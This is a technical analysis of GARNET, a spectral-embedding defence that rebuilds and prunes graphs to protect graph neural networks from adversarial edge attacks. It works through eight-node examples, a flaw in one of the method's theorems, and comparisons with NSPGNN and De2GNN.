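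Eigenvectors with strongly negative eigenvalues describe graphs in which dissimilar nodes tend to connect. Rubin-Delanchy, Priebe and colleagues (2017) argue in *A statistical interpretation of spectral embedding* that researchers overlook such structure too readily. In their experience, real networks often have about as many important negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Trees are an extreme case because their spectra are always symmetric around zero. Sparse citation networks contain many tree-like parts, so it would be surprising if the fifty dominant eigenvalues of Cora were all positive.

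A graph in which four buyers each have an edge to all four sellers, with no other edges, shows how bad the loss can get. Its normalised adjacency matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and six zeros. A rank-2 truncated SVD reconstructs this matrix exactly. GARNET's embedding with $r = 2$ keeps the eigenvalue 1 and one of the zeros instead of −1. The zero eigenvalue gives its eigenvector zero weight, so all eight nodes land on the same point and buyers can't be distinguished from sellers.

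Adding the eigenvector for −1 separates the two sides but doesn't fix this. Each buyer's nearest neighbours are then the other three buyers, and the resulting 3-nearest-neighbour graph contains none of the original 16 edges. The problem is using distance at all. In Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues' model, the probability of an edge comes from a product of coordinates in which the "negative" coordinates count with a minus sign, so two linked nodes need not be close together. They also show that ordinary distances between such points aren't well defined, because equally valid versions of the same embedding put the points at different distances. They warn against k-means clustering for this reason, and the warning seems to apply equally to nearest-neighbour search. Leaving out the negative eigenvalues, as GARNET does, at least avoids the problem of ill-defined distances.

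(Linking buyers to buyers is perfectly sensible if the aim is to predict who is a buyer. It just isn't a recovery of the clean graph.)

### The eight-node example

The example graph from the first section has two fully connected groups, nodes 1 to 4 and nodes 5 to 8, joined by the adversarial edge 4–5. With $r = 2$, the eigenvalues are 0 and 0.113. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 are at (0.340, 0.352), node 4 is at (0.392, 0.268), node 5 is at (0.392, −0.268), and nodes 6, 7 and 8 are at (0.340, −0.352). The first coordinate reflects only the number of neighbours. The second coordinate separates the classes, and the adversarial edge has moved nodes 4 and 5 closer together along it.

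| Pair of nodes | In the attacked graph | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | genuine edge | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | genuine edge | 0.010 |
| 4 and 5 | adversarial edge | 0.288 |
| 4 and 6 | no edge | 0.387 |
| 1 and 6 | no edge | 0.495 |

Before the attack, the squared distance was 0 for every pair of nodes in the same class and 0.5 for every pair in different classes. The one bad edge changed these distances noticeably, but nodes in different classes are still much farther apart than nodes in the same class.

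With $k = 3$, every node's three nearest neighbours are its three classmates, so the base graph is exactly the clean graph, with its 12 genuine edges. The rank-2 approximation in the previous section used the same kind of information but produced nonzero weights for all 28 pairs. The clean graph's adjacency matrix has rank 8, so no rank-2 matrix can equal it, but choosing nearest neighbours recovers it exactly from two coordinates per node.

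With $k = 4$ the result is much worse, because each node has only three others in its class and its fourth neighbour has to come from the other class. Node 4's fourth neighbour is node 5, which restores the adversarial edge. Node 5 is also the fourth neighbour of nodes 1, 2 and 3, and node 4 is the fourth neighbour of nodes 6, 7 and 8, which adds six edges that are in neither the clean graph nor the attacked one. Seven of the 19 edges now cross between classes. Keeping only mutual neighbours would remove the six new edges and give the attacked graph again.

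This sharp jump from $k = 3$ to $k = 4$ comes from the tiny classes. If a graph had hundreds of nodes per class and the classes were as well separated as they are here, each node could be linked to dozens of neighbours before any came from another class.

### How many eigenvectors to use

Deng and colleagues set $r$ to roughly ten times the number of classes. They apply this rule loosely, using 50 for the four small graphs, which have three to seven classes, and 500 for ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products, which have 40 and 47. Since the number of classes depends on the task, not the size of the graph, the computation needed for the embedding grows only in proportion to the number of edges.

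The rule is based on the eigengap heuristic. In a graph with $c$ well-separated clusters, the first $c$ eigenvalues are close to 0 and the next one is clearly larger. Von Luxburg explains why this gap is useful with the Davis–Kahan theorem from perturbation theory. When the Laplacian changes slightly, the space spanned by the first $r$ eigenvectors moves by at most about the size of the change divided by the gap after the $r$-th eigenvalue. A wide gap therefore helps a defender by limiting how far the embedding can move.

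But this argument supports cutting at the gap, and keeping ten times as many eigenvectors as classes goes well past it if classes and clusters coincide. Around the 50th eigenvalue, neighbouring eigenvalues may be very close together, and the theorem then guarantees little about the embedding as a whole. A small attack could swap some of the last eigenvectors for others. The first few would still be stable, and with dozens of coordinates the loss of a few may not matter much. Von Luxburg also notes that the gap gets harder to see as clusters become noisier or overlap more, so cutting exactly at it would be difficult on many real graphs.

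Deng and colleagues expect a larger $r$ to bring the learned graph closer to the clean graph. This is reasonable if the eigenvectors come from the clean graph, but the defender has only the attacked one, so raising $r$ involves the same trade-off as raising the rank in truncated SVD. The factor of ten is a compromise that worked in their experiments, and the theory only loosely supports it.

### Finding the neighbours

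Computing the distance between every pair of nodes is infeasible for large graphs. The 2.4 million nodes of ogbn-products, for example, form about three trillion pairs. GARNET therefore uses an approximate method, the hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) index, which Malkov and Yashunin (2016) designed for general similarity search in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*.

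The index is itself a stack of graphs. The bottom layer contains every point, and each higher layer contains a random subset of the points below it. The layers shrink exponentially with height, so the top layer has very few points and long links. A search starts in the top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked point closest to the query. When no linked point is closer than the current one, the search drops down a layer and continues from there. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest points found so far and explores their links, stopping when the nearest unexplored candidate is farther from the query than every point on the list. The number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of points.

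The search can miss some neighbours. Malkov and Yashunin measure its quality by recall, the share of the true $k$ nearest neighbours that it finds, and a longer list raises recall at the cost of time. One detail of the index is helpful for spectral embeddings, whose points tend to form tight clusters. If each new point were linked simply to its closest neighbours, the clusters could lose contact with each other, and a search that started in the wrong one would never get out. The index therefore links a new point to a candidate only if the candidate is closer to the new point than to any point already chosen. This favours links in different directions, some of which lead to other clusters. (These links only guide the search. They don't become edges of the base graph.)

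A missed neighbour means one missing edge in the base graph. With 30 or 50 neighbours per node, a few such errors are probably harmless.

### Are linked nodes really close together?

Building a nearest-neighbour graph only recovers genuine edges if linked nodes lie close together in the embedding. Deng and colleagues support this with a theorem. If $\lambda_r \le 1$, it states, the squared lengths of all the edges add up to at most a quarter of $r$:

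$$\sum_{\text{edges }(i,j)} \|V_i - V_j\|^2 \;\le\; 0.25\,r$$

This would be a very strong guarantee. The total across Cora's 5,069 edges would be 12.5, and it would be no larger for a graph with a million edges and the same $r$.

The proof sums over the eigenvectors $v_k$. For each one, it replaces the sum of $(v_k(i) - v_k(j))^2$ over the edges with $v_k^\top L_{\text{norm}}\, v_k$, which equals $\lambda_k$. With the weight, each eigenvector contributes $(1-\lambda_k)\lambda_k$, which is at most 0.25.

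The replacement is the mistake. The plain sum of squared differences belongs to the *unnormalised* Laplacian $L$, whereas the normalised one needs the degree-rescaled sum from the first section. What the proof actually establishes is therefore

$$\sum_{\text{edges }(i,j)} \left\|\frac{V_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{V_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{r} (1-\lambda_k)\lambda_k \;\le\; 0.25\,r$$

The theorem holds for these rescaled rows but not for the rows of $V$. The four-dimensional hypercube is a counterexample. It has 16 nodes, one for each string of four bits, and an edge between any two strings that differ in a single bit, so there are 32 edges and every node has degree 4. The five smallest eigenvalues of its normalised Laplacian are 0, which occurs once, and 0.5, which occurs four times. With $r = 5$, the endpoints of each edge differ in one coordinate by $2 \times \tfrac14 \times \sqrt{0.5}$,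 which gives a squared length of 0.125. The sum over the 32 edges is 4, which exceeds the stated bound of 1.25. Dividing each row by $\sqrt{4}$ reduces the sum to 1, which is within the bound.

The theorem also assumes that every row $V_i$ has length one. The proof never uses this assumption, and the definition of $V$ rules it out when $r$ is small, because the squared lengths of all the rows add up to at most $r$. On Cora, for example, there are 2,485 rows and $r$ is 50. Rescaling the rows afterwards doesn't make the bound hold. On the hypercube, it raises the sum from 4 to about 21.

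Something useful survives, though. On a regular graph, where all nodes have the same degree, one can compare the edges with all pairs of nodes:

$$\frac{\text{mean squared length of an edge}}{\text{mean squared distance of a pair}} = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_{k=2}^{r}(1-\lambda_k)\lambda_k}{\sum_{k=2}^{r}(1-\lambda_k)}$$

Apart from the first factor, which is close to 1 on large graphs, the right-hand side is a weighted mean of the eigenvalues $\lambda_2$ to $\lambda_r$. If these are around 0.1, the average squared length of an edge is about a tenth of the average squared distance between random pairs of nodes. On the hypercube, where they are all 0.5, the ratio is 0.47, so edges are only modestly shorter than the distances between random pairs. The eight-node example isn't quite regular, but its ratio is about 0.10, close to its second eigenvalue of 0.113. So the premise of the base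 graph holds on average for graphs with pronounced clusters and small eigenvalues, and gets weaker as the eigenvalues rise.

Even so, two linked nodes can be closer together than a random pair without being among each other's nearest 30 of 2,484 possible neighbours. More fundamentally, the defender computes $V$ from the attacked graph, so the identity and the ratio cover all of that graph's edges, including the adversarial ones, and don't show which edges are long. In the eight-node example, the adversarial edge alone accounts for 83% of the sum of squared edge lengths, which is 0.346. GARNET works there because a few edges can be very long without raising the average much, and those few happen to be the attacker's. The nearest-neighbour graph would also drop a genuine edge that bridges two clusters, since that edge would be long too.

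### Nodes with few links

Dividing by the square root of the degree also helps in practice. A node's entries in the normalised Laplacian's eigenvectors tend to grow with the square root of its degree, so without the division, poorly connected nodes would lie near the origin whatever community they belong to.

With two equally large communities, no edges between them, and $r = 2$, a node of degree $d$ sits, up to a common scale, at $\sqrt d\,(1, 1)$ in the first community and at $\sqrt d\,(1, -1)$ in the second. The squared distance between two nodes of degree 1 in opposite communities is 4, while between a node of degree 1 and a node of degree 9 in the *same* community it is 8. A poorly connected node can therefore be closer to a node in the other community than to the hub of its own. It will first link to other poorly connected nodes in its own community, which are at distance 0 in this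 idealised case, so it can link to the other community only if there aren't enough of these.

Dividing each row by $\sqrt{d_i}$ would put all nodes of a community at the same point and make the theorem true. Scaling every row to length one also works in this example. Deng and colleagues describe the base graph as an efficient way to keep only the $k$ largest entries in each row of $VV^\top$, but the nearest rows are guaranteed to be the ones with the largest entries only if all rows have the same length. However, von Luxburg warns that this kind of scaling also magnifies the noise in very short rows. GARNET's published algorithm includes neither step. The average node in Cora has about four neighbours and many have fewer, so both steps would be worth testing.

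### How many neighbours to use

Deng and colleagues varied $k$ between 10 and 100 and found that adversarial accuracy changed little. They recommend values between 30 and 80, where the best results usually fell. Their main experiments use 30 for Cora and 50 for the other datasets.

These are large numbers for sparse graphs. The usual nearest-neighbour graph on $n$ nodes has between $nk/2$ and $nk$ edges, depending on how many of the choices are mutual. For Cora with $k = 30$, that is 37,000 to 75,000 edges, or seven to fifteen times as many as in the original, so most of the base graph's edges are new. Deng and colleagues intend the base graph to be a generous list of candidates that contains most of the clean edges, and the pruning step then has to shorten it.

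This description fits dense graphs less well, because the first phase has to *replace* a good part of the graph. Squirrel has about 198,000 edges (the 396,846 in Deng and colleagues' statistics evidently counts every link twice). A base graph with $k = 50$ has between 130,000 and 260,000 edges, so it could contain nearly all the original edges only if it consisted mostly of them.

Theory gives little help with choosing $k$. Von Luxburg reports that, for points from a well-behaved distribution, a $k$ of the order of $\log n$ is enough to keep the graph connected as $n$ grows, and she suggests it as a first guess for very large graphs. For Cora, the natural logarithm of $n$ is about 8, and GARNET's values are well above that. Von Luxburg wants the graph connected because a disconnected one would distort a clustering. It's less clear that connectedness is good for a purifier, since the best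 result in the eight-node example was a graph in two separate pieces.

The broad plateau between 10 and 100 makes it easier to pick a value. The experiment measured only the accuracy at the end of the procedure, so it doesn't show whether all these base graphs recover the clean edges equally well.

### Structure, features or both

Attackers who only change edges leave the node features intact, so it is natural to ask why one should embed the attacked structure at all. Deng and colleagues tested the alternatives with a GCN as the backbone. One version built the nearest-neighbour graph from the features alone. Another joined each node's features to its spectral coordinates and searched for neighbours in the combined space. Nettack changed five edges per target, and Metattack changed 20% of the edges. Each cell gives the clean accuracy and then the adversarial accuracy, in percent:

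| Graph that the GCN used | Cora, Nettack | Cora, Metattack | Pubmed, Nettack | Pubmed, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given graph, no defence | 80.96 / 55.66 | 81.35 / 56.28 | 87.26 / 66.67 | 87.16 / 77.20 |
| Features alone | 52.65 / 52.65 | 56.44 / 56.44 | 83.01 / 83.01 | 78.66 / 78.66 |
| GARNET, structure alone | 81.08 / 67.04 | 79.64 / 73.89 | 87.96 / 86.12 | 85.37 / 85.14 |
| GARNET, structure and features | 83.73 / 64.35 | 81.93 / 71.97 | 88.76 / 86.56 | 86.16 / 84.88 |

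These attacks don't affect the graph built from features, so its two numbers are always the same. On Cora, it does no better than the undefended GCN does on the attacked graph, and it falls short of the 62% that Jin, Ma and colleagues measured there for a network that ignores edges (in a somewhat different set-up). Word lists are evidently a poor guide to which Cora papers belong together, and the GCN spreads the errors by averaging over the wrong neighbours. Features are much more informative on Pubmed.

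Combining the two raised clean accuracy in all four columns and lowered adversarial accuracy in three. The largest drop, from 67.04% to 64.35%, is about the size of the standard deviation across runs, so any single drop could be noise. Still, the pattern is a little odd, because the attacks didn't touch the features, so adding them should, if anything, help more under attack.

Scale may partly explain this. The published algorithm simply joins the two vectors. On Cora, the squared length of a spectral row is at most 0.02 on average, while two papers with 15 words each, three of them shared, have raw feature vectors at a squared distance of 24. Without rescaling, the features would almost entirely determine the neighbours, and the results would resemble those for features alone, which they clearly don't. So the outcome must depend on how the two parts are weighted, and a different weighting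 might well do better under attack.

Deng and colleagues use the combined version only for homophilic graphs, since linking nodes with similar features assumes that neighbours resemble each other. GARNET's usual version does not make that assumption. An attacker who can also edit features could use them to attack the combined version. Deng and colleagues suggest applying truncated SVD to the feature matrix first to counter this, but they do not test it. Other methods compare nodes by language-model embeddings of their text instead of raw word lists.

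### How much of the clean graph comes back

In their ablation tests, Deng and colleagues found that a GNN trained on the unpruned base graph had higher adversarial accuracy than one trained on the attacked graph. They take this as confirmation that the first phase recovers clean edges, but the result fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that the base graph links nodes of the same class whether or not they had an edge before.

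They also directly measured how well GARNET recovers the clean graph's neighbourhoods. After Metattack changed 20% of the edges, they picked five nodes at random and listed the nodes within two steps of each, once in the clean graph and once in GARNET's finished graph. Recall is the share of the clean list that also appears in GARNET's list, and precision is the share of GARNET's list that also appears in the clean list. On Cora, recall averaged 0.94 and precision 0.65. On Chameleon, recall averaged 0.87 and precision 0.59.

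Five nodes is a very small sample, and there are other reasons for caution. The measure counts nodes within two steps rather than edges, so a former neighbour that is now two steps away still counts as recovered. The ratio of recall to precision suggests that GARNET's neighbourhoods were nearly 50% larger than the clean ones, which makes high recall easier to achieve. (A graph with every possible edge would have a recall of 1.) Metattack mostly adds edges, so most clean neighbours are still within two steps after the attack, and the attacked graph must have high recall too. A clear rise in *precision* from the attacked graph to GARNET's graph would show that the purification worked, but Deng and colleagues don't report the attacked graph's precision.

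They argue that the extra edges that lower precision are useful, since they probably join nodes that are far apart in the clean graph but play similar roles in its broad structure. This could explain why GARNET sometimes beats an undefended GNN even on clean heterophilic graphs. On unattacked Squirrel, for instance, it raised GPRGNN's accuracy on the Nettack targets from 41.36% to 44.91%. The explanation seems plausible, but it also implies that GARNET does something other than recover the clean graph.

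The homophily scores give a further hint:

| | Cora | Pubmed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| GARNET's graph | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that GARNET produces a homophilic graph when the clean graph is homophilic and a heterophilic one when it is heterophilic. The results for Cora and Pubmed are real evidence for this, because random edges would have far lower homophily. The evidence from Chameleon and Squirrel is much weaker. Each has five classes, and with classes of similar size, random edges would have a homophily score of about 0.20, so a graph unrelated to the original could also pass as heterophilic.

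Finally, they point out that GARNET's graph has nearly the same rank as the clean graph, whereas truncated SVD reduces the rank to 50. The eight-node example shows how that can happen. But almost any sparse graph with irregular edges has a high rank, so the high rank only shows that GARNET avoids the rank reduction that truncated SVD causes.

### Neighbour graphs built from other similarities

A nearest-neighbour graph can be built from any measure of similarity, and two later defences use measures that involve the features. In *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, Zhu and Ai (2024) looked for a measure that would also work on heterophilic graphs. On Chameleon, comparing the features of an edge's two end nodes hardly distinguished malicious edges from ordinary ones. When they summed the features over each node's neighbours, or over the nodes two steps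 away, before making the comparison, the malicious edges clearly stood out as joining dissimilar nodes. After five or ten rounds of summing, the difference vanished because all the nodes had become too similar.

They also offer a proof that attackers prefer such pairs, for a GCN without nonlinearities. The proof yields a formula that multiplies the similarity of each pair by the product of the two nodes' prediction errors. That product can be positive or negative, so the formula alone doesn't establish that a lower similarity always means a more damaging edge, and the measurements are better evidence.

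The NSPGNN model builds two kinds of graph from these neighbour sums. Positive graphs connect each node to the $k$ most similar nodes, and negative graphs connect it to the $k$ least similar ones. The network averages features along positive edges, as a GCN does, and emphasises differences along negative edges. Learned weights balance one-step and two-step similarity.

In the eight-node example, if nodes 1 to 4 have the feature vector (1, 0) and nodes 5 to 8 have (0, 1), the neighbours' features sum to (3, 0) for node 1, (3, 1) for node 4 and (1, 3) for node 5. The cosine similarity of these sums is 0.95 for nodes 1 and 4 but only 0.6 for nodes 4 and 5, so $k = 3$ again leaves out the adversarial edge and $k = 4$ restores it. The attack affects this measure directly, since the sum for node 4 includes node 5, and the effect would be larger for a node with few neighbours. GARNET's coordinates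 depend on the whole graph, so the attack should change them less, but they normally can't use features as Zhu and Ai's measure can.

Zhu and Ai compared the two methods on three heterophilic graphs under Minmax, an attack from the same paper as PGD. These are accuracies in percent on the clean graph and after the attack had changed 25% of the edges:

| | GARNET, clean | GARNET, attacked | NSPGNN, clean | NSPGNN, attacked |
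|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 67.74 | 47.79 | 73.84 | 53.05 |
| Squirrel | 47.82 | 33.19 | 62.21 | 41.53 |
| Crocodile | 68.53 | 60.76 | 71.96 | 59.36 |

NSPGNN is more accurate than GARNET in five of the six comparisons, by a wide margin on Squirrel. Yet its accuracy fell more than GARNET's under attack on every graph, by 20.7 points against 14.6 on Squirrel. Much of its lead therefore exists before the attack. It seems to be a better classifier for heterophilic graphs, but it's less clear that it is a better defence. Under Metattack with 20% of the edges changed, it led GARNET by 63.53% to 55.09% on Chameleon and by 51.20% to 38.12% on Squirrel. The negative graphs contributed little to this, since NSPGNN still reached 63.14% and 49.98% without them.

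Zhu and Ai also object that GARNET's strong assumption of a Gaussian graphical model harms the quality of the base graph. In such a model, the data are independent samples from a multivariate normal distribution, and two nodes share an edge if their values remain related once all the other nodes' values are known. GARNET treats the columns of $V$ as the samples, but the assumption can't literally hold, because the columns are orthogonal by construction and have different lengths, so they are neither independent nor identically distributed. Deng and colleagues have a partial answer, since the same optimisation problem can be interpreted as a kind of matrix fitting that doesn't require normal data.

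However, this objection doesn't apply to the base graph, because the eigenvector computation and nearest-neighbour search that build it don't assume any distribution. The Gaussian model motivates the search for a sparse graph and supplies the pruning rule, so a bad assumption would affect the pruning stage. Zhu and Ai's comparison doesn't separate that stage from the construction of the base graph.

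Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, use a nearest-neighbour graph alongside the given graph. They are concerned that defences, like GNNs in general, do worst on nodes with few neighbours. Their model, De2GNN, first cleans the given graph by deleting edges between nodes with dissimilar features, much as GCN-Jaccard does, and then adds edges from poorly connected nodes to nodes that a preliminary GNN assigns to the same class. Separately, it builds a nearest-neighbour graph from the features alone. One GNN runs on each graph, and an attention mechanism sets how much weight each graph gets for each node.

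After Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, De2GNN reached 75.4% accuracy on Cora, 71.7% on Citeseer and 84.7% on Pubmed, compared to 72.3%, 70.2% and 83.5% for GCN-Jaccard. Fang and colleagues didn't include GARNET in the comparison. They also removed one component at a time and measured accuracy on the nodes with at most five neighbours. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points on Cora, 0.8 on Citeseer and 1.1 on Pubmed when they removed the nearest-neighbour graph, and by 9 to 12 points when they stopped deleting dissimilar edges.

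## Pruning the rebuilt graph by spectral embedding distortion

A kNN graph gives every node at least *k* links, whether or not it has *k* true neighbours. Many of the extra links are harmless because they join papers in the same field. But a node in a sparse part of the embedding is linked to more distant nodes, some of which may belong to another community.

Von Luxburg illustrates this with points drawn from two crescents and a sparse round cloud. The nearest-neighbour graph links points in the cloud to points in a much denser crescent. She considers this useful for clustering, but in a purifier it lets in bad edges. Attacked nodes are probably especially vulnerable, because the edges added by the attack have pulled their coordinates away from their own community.

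GARNET's second phase therefore scores every edge of the base graph and prunes some of them. Deng and colleagues derive the score from a statistical model, but their implementation uses a much simpler rule.

### The Gaussian graphical model

A Gaussian graphical model links two nodes if their values remain related once all the other values are known. Nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked exactly when the entry $\Theta_{ij}$ is nonzero, where the precision matrix $\Theta$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the values.

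GARNET uses a restricted version, $\Theta = L + I/\sigma^2$, where $L$ is the Laplacian of a graph with edge weights $w_{ij} \ge 0$ and $\sigma^2$ is a constant. Each off-diagonal entry is then $-w_{ij}$, so finding the best $\Theta$ amounts to finding the best edge weights. The data are the weighted spectral embedding $V$ of the attacked graph, and each of its $r$ columns counts as one observation of all the nodes. The objective to maximise is

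$$F = \log\det\Theta - \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{tr}(VV^\top\Theta) - \alpha\|\Theta\|_1$$

The first two terms are the log-likelihood of the data, apart from constants. The third term penalises non-zero entries, and Deng and colleagues set its weight $\alpha$ to zero because pruning makes the graph sparse anyway.

Apart from a constant, the trace in the second term is the sum of $w_{ij}\|V_i - V_j\|^2$ over all edges, so this term lowers $F$ in proportion to each edge's weight and squared length. If it were the only term, the best graph would have no edges, but the log-determinant grows with every added weight. When $\sigma^2$ is very large, the log-determinant equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the number of spanning trees (ways of connecting all the nodes without a loop), with each tree counted by the product of its edge weights. Maximising $F$ thus means connecting the nodes in many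 ways while avoiding long edges.

Solving this problem exactly takes at least on the order of $n^2$ operations per step for $n$ nodes, because any pair of nodes could share an edge. GARNET considers only the edges of the base graph and checks whether increasing each edge's weight would raise or lower $F$.

### From the objective to a score for each edge

Feng (2021), in *SGL*, worked out the answer for a different problem, the reconstruction of electrical circuits from voltage measurements. (The same objective and its derivative already appear in *GRASPEL* (2019).) Suppose the weight of edge $i$–$j$ grows by a small amount $\delta w$, which changes the Laplacian by $\delta L$. Every eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ and eigenvector $u_k$ shifts slightly:

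$$(L + \delta L)(u_k + \delta u_k) = (\lambda_k + \delta\lambda_k)(u_k + \delta u_k)$$

Subtracting $Lu_k = \lambda_k u_k$ and dropping products of two small quantities leaves

$$L\,\delta u_k + \delta L\,u_k = \lambda_k\,\delta u_k + \delta\lambda_k\,u_k$$

Now multiply from the left by $u_k^\top$. Because $L$ is symmetric, the first term on each side becomes $\lambda_k u_k^\top \delta u_k$, and the two cancel. What remains is the change in the eigenvalue:

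$$\delta\lambda_k = u_k^\top\,\delta L\,u_k = \delta w\,\big(u_k(i) - u_k(j)\big)^2$$

The log-determinant is the sum of $\log(\lambda_k + 1/\sigma^2)$ over all the eigenvalues, so the derivative of the objective is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_{ij}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\big(u_k(i) - u_k(j)\big)^2}{\lambda_k + 1/\sigma^2} \;-\; \frac{1}{r}\|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

Deng and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ to infinity in their experiments. The sum over $k$ then becomes the effective resistance $R_{ij}$ between the two nodes in the base graph. The first eigenvector drops out because it is constant. The derivative is thus a distance in the base graph minus a rescaled distance in the attacked graph's embedding.

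With only two nodes and one edge of weight $w$, the resistance is $1/w$, and the derivative is zero at $w = r/\|V_i - V_j\|^2$. The best weight therefore decreases as the edge gets longer. In larger graphs, every edge that keeps a positive weight at the optimum satisfies $R_{ij} = \|V_i - V_j\|^2/r$.

To avoid computing all $n$ eigenvectors of the base graph, Deng and colleagues keep the first $r$. They put $u_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k + 1/\sigma^2}$ into the columns of a matrix $U$, and compare the two distances by division instead of subtraction. The result is the spectral embedding distortion:

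$$s_{ij} = \frac{\|U_i - U_j\|^2}{\|V_i - V_j\|^2}$$

**GARNET prunes an edge if $s_{ij}$ is below a threshold $\gamma$.** A low value means the two nodes are far apart in the attacked graph's embedding even though the base graph connects them closely.

GARNET starts with too many edges and removes those with low distortion, although the term "distortion" suggests that a high value is bad. The term makes more sense in Feng's procedure, which starts from a sparse tree and adds edges. There, a high value means that two nodes are close in the data but far apart in the current graph, and adding an edge between them reduces the distortion.

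### Would the best graph be the clean graph?

Deng and colleagues argue that the optimum approaches the clean graph as $r$ grows. On the learned graph, effective resistances match the distances in the data. If those distances also matched effective resistances on the clean graph, the two graphs would have the same resistances and hence the same edges.

The second match does not hold for $V$ as they define it, even with clean eigenvectors. Effective resistance divides each squared difference by the corresponding eigenvalue of the ordinary Laplacian, whereas $V$ uses the normalised Laplacian and multiplies by $|1-\lambda|$. Deng and colleagues add the condition "with proper normalization", but the required change would make $V$ a different embedding.

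Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2024) do use the resistance weights in *SAGMAN*, a later method that shares some authors with GARNET. On Cora, they found a correlation of 0.82 between exact resistances and distances computed from 50 eigenvectors, and 0.99 with 500 eigenvectors. The argument may therefore work for SAGMAN's embedding, but it gives little support to GARNET's.

### The approximations on eight nodes

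With $k = 4$, the base graph of the eight-node example has 19 edges, seven of which cross between the groups. Nodes 4 and 5 each link to all seven other nodes, and the remaining nodes have four links each. The example is a useful test because the base graph alone does not indicate which group node 4 belongs to.

The table gives the exact derivative, its approximation with $r = 2$, and the resulting distortion. All edges have weight 1.

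| Edges | Number | Squared distance in $V$ | Effective resistance | Exact derivative | Squared distance in $U$ | Approximate derivative | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among 1–3 and among 6–8 | 6 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |
| 4 or 5 with its own group | 6 | 0.010 | 0.363 | 0.358 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 8.5 |
| The adversarial edge 4–5 | 1 | 0.288 | 0.250 | 0.106 | 0 | −0.144 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 with the rest of the other group | 6 | 0.387 | 0.363 | 0.169 | 0.083 | −0.110 | 0.22 |

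The distortion ranks the edges correctly. Any threshold between 0.22 and 8.5 removes all seven crossing edges, as long as the software keeps the six edges for which $s$ is undefined.

The exact derivative, however, is positive for every edge, so by the objective itself all the weights should increase and no edge should be pruned. This happens because the starting weight of 1, which was arbitrary, is too low. Doubling all the weights halves the resistances and makes the derivative negative for exactly the seven crossing edges.

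A good reason to use a ratio is that doubling every weight leaves the ranking by $s$ unchanged, although it changes the sign of some derivatives. The drawback is that the threshold $\gamma$ no longer has a natural value. The derivative changes sign at $s = 1/r$, but that point depends on the scale of the weights, so Deng and colleagues treat $\gamma$ as a setting to tune.

The same problem would be worse on Cora. Over all pairs of nodes, the squared distance in $V$ averages at most 0.04, so the second term of the derivative averages at most 0.0008. The effective resistances of all edges in a connected, unweighted graph add up to $n - 1$. With $k = 30$, the base graph has at most 75,000 edges, so the average resistance is at least 0.033. If all edges have weight 1, the exact derivative should be positive for nearly all of them, and pruning by its sign would remove almost no edges.

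#### Using r eigenvectors instead of all

*SF-SGL* (Zhang, Zhao and Feng, 2023) gives a fuller version of the derivation, in which the only step marked as approximate is cutting the sum to $r$ eigenvectors. Each non-constant eigenvector contributes exactly 1 to the total resistance over all edges, because its squared differences add up to its eigenvalue, which the formula then divides out. On Cora, the first 50 eigenvectors include the constant one, so they account for only 49/2,484 of the total, or about 2%.

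So $\|U_i - U_j\|^2$ measures only how far apart two nodes are in the broad layout of the base graph, and is not really an estimate of the effective resistance. Feng points out that the truncated value is always lower than the exact one, which makes every edge look less worth keeping. He finds that fewer than five eigenvectors are enough to identify the most influential edges in circuits, but there he needs only the top of the ranking.

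The error helps in the example, where the approximate derivative with $r = 2$ is negative for exactly the seven edges that should be removed, without any rescaling. But this is only one small graph, and the truncation also gives the six edges among coinciding nodes a score of 0/0.

Coinciding nodes also occur outside the toy graph, because two papers whose only link is to the same third paper always get identical rows in $V$. The objective then has no maximum when $\alpha = 0$, since raising the weight between the two papers keeps increasing the log-determinant without reducing the rest of the objective. The penalty would have prevented this, though Feng is right that dropping it does not change the ranking by the derivative.

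#### One pruning pass instead of convergence

Feng's procedure adds a small batch of edges, recomputes the eigenvectors, and repeats until no candidate edge has a derivative above a small tolerance. On a mesh with 10,000 nodes, this took about 40 rounds. GARNET instead scores all the edges and prunes the graph in a single round.

Stopping the optimisation early saves time, and it could also be better for a defence than running it to the end. Suppose we remove the six new crossing edges from the example and recompute the scores. The adversarial edge is now the only connection between the groups, so its resistance is 1 and its exact derivative is 0.856, the highest in the graph. An optimiser would raise its weight to about 7.

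This follows from the log-determinant, because a graph in two pieces has no spanning tree. With infinite $\sigma^2$, the objective therefore falls to minus infinity as the last connection between the pieces disappears. The clean graph in the example is in two pieces, so full optimisation could never recover it. The conflict is milder on the real test graphs Cora and Pubmed, for which Deng and colleagues use the largest connected component. But the objective still favours edges that bridge poorly connected regions, and attackers often add such edges.

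#### Treating the columns as independent samples

The columns of $V$ are not independent samples, as the previous section explained. The derivative is still correct, because the calculation works for any matrix $V$. But the statistical interpretation no longer holds, so a missing edge doesn't show that two nodes are independent given the others, and $F$ is not a likelihood. Zhang and colleagues also give a matrix-fitting interpretation, which is legitimate but doesn't explain why the result should be free of adversarial edges.

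### The simplified rule

Computing $U$ takes a second round of eigenvectors, this time on a base graph that is much denser than the original. Deng and colleagues therefore drop the numerator and prune an edge whenever

$$\|V_i - V_j\|^2 > \gamma'$$

The direction has flipped because the distance is in the denominator, so a long edge has a low distortion. In the example, a threshold of 0.1 removes all seven crossing edges and keeps all 12 genuine ones, leaving the clean graph.

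They justify the shortcut by arguing, with a citation to von Luxburg's tutorial, that the first eigenvectors of a dense graph vary little from node to node. The numerator should then be similar for all edges, leaving the denominator to determine the ranking. They also say the simplified rule did not lower GARNET's accuracy, but they give no figures for the comparison.

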